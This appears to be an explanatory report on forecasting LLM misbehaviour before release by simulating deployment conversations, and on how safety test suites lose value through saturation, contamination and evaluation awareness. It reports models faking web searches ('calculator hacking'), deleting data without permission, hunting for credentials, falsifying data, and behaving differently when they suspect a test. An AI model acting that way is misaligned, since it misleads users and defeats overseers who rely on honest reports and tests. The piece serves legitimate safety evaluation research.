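In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method at OpenAI for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. They took random conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model then wrote the next reply. A language-model grader labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given label was the forecast rate for that kind. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

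The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excludes business customers, developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. For the last model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included a software improvement they made after the model's release.

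They compared the method with OpenAI's suite of difficult prompts, which are real requests that earlier models had handled badly. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, little better than chance. This comparison includes only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the difficult prompts don't cover the other categories. Across all categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time for changes of that size.

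The gap is large but may be based on few cases. The two percentages are consistent with 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. If those are the counts, the exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.06, so the result would be only suggestive. The comparison is also a little unfair to the difficult prompts, because OpenAI built that suite to stress the model and warns in its system cards that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A suite that poorly predicts how often ordinary users will see a failure can still be a good test of whether a model handles the worst requests.

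The simulation found it harder to beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but the results for GPT-5.4 didn't support it (p = 0.66). The table shows in how many categories the simulation came closer to the real rate than each of the other forecasts.

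| Change in the real rate | Closer than the difficult prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 |
| Smaller | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The method did well when behaviour changed a lot and badly when it hardly changed, but a developer learns which categories changed a lot only after the release. Before then, a forecast that a rate will double could be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

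The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. The rates still didn't match those in real use, so the problem lay mainly in the simulated environment, not the choice of conversations. The researchers estimate that without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the suspected cause, a difference in how the software generated responses, but only a forecast for a later model can show whether the fix worked.

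Over three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast five times too high in every category would still have a perfect correlation. The average error was a factor of 1.75, small enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but too large to check a margin of a few tenths. The grader may also make errors that affect the forecast and the real rate equally, so the two could agree and both be wrong. The researchers were testing their own employer's method, so an independent trial would be valuable.

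Outside testers could run at least a rough version of such a trial without a company's private data. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

OpenAI used a version of this method before releasing Astra. It had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the final step of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Even if no task was flagged for both models, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Astra did, however, search for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

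Simulation can miss failures too. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model has new abilities. Deliberately difficult tests are still the better way to look for rare and severe failures.

### How a suite loses its value

A test suite can become less informative even if its prompts never change, most simply through saturation, when models score close to the maximum. Astra withstood 99.99% of user attempts to override its standing instructions, so a later model has almost no room to improve on that test. A test can also stop being useful well below 100% if the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, a perfect model would score about 97%, and differences near that level would mostly reflect the judge's errors.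 OpenAI thinks HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, is approaching such a limit for leading models. It recommends a version for clinicians instead, because gains on that version have been a better predictor of gains on other tests.

A test suite also becomes less useful if its prompts, or close variants, enter a model's training data. The score then mostly measures how well the model learned those prompts, and much less how it handles others. A developer can cause this without cheating, by training each new version on fixes for the last one's failures. Automated red teaming speeds this up because the same attacker can write thousands of training examples and test prompts. This is why OpenAI's use of a separate attacker for half of its prompts was worthwhile, and why the rate on that half matters most.

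A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured signs of this in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, and searched the model's written reasoning for comments about being tested or graded.

| Sign that the model could recognise a test | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
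|---|---|---|
| A separate copy identified the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The reasoning discussed grading or oversight | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

The first row shows only that the model could identify a test when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The other rows are more worrying because nobody had asked the model about testing. All three rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. This is probably the method's clearest advantage over an ordinary test suite.

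Test recognition matters most in a comparison when one version recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose both versions fail 10% of the time when they take a request to be real and 2% when they suspect a test. If the baseline suspects a test in 20% of attempts, its fail rate is 8.4%. If the candidate suspects one in 60%, its fail rate is 5.2%, although customers would see no improvement.

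Astra's results raise this concern. In the simulation of coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the check can exclude only awareness that the model puts into words. Astra often writes shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, so it may have recognised more tests than the monitor could detect.

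Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

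Awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe, because a model that believes nothing is real may be more careless. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could get hurt, the test overstates the danger. But UK AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

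### Old tests and new ones

These problems limit what a good score on a fixed suite can prove, but they interfere less with the suite's main job, which is detecting regressions. If a prompt that passed on the last ten versions fails on the new one, something has changed, and it makes little difference whether engineers once trained on that prompt. A failure is especially informative when the developer has already tried to fix the model's response to that prompt. Saturation doesn't hinder regression testing either. A model recognizing that it is being tested is a more serious problem, because a model that behaves well only in tests could lose a safeguard in real use and still pass the suite.

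Fresh prompts can show whether a fix works beyond the wording that prompted it. Adaptive attackers go further by looking for a particular model's weaknesses, as OpenAI's red-teamers did when they found new ways past Astra's safeguards. But their results are harder to compare across models, because each model gets a different test, and a better attacker next year could make a safer model look worse. Developers can reduce this problem by having the same attackers test both versions of a model, with the same limit on attempts.

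Once engineers have fixed a new jailbreak, they can add it to the regression suite. OpenAI similarly began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process after rolling back a model update in April 2025. Before the release, a few testers had a vague impression of the problem but couldn't name it.
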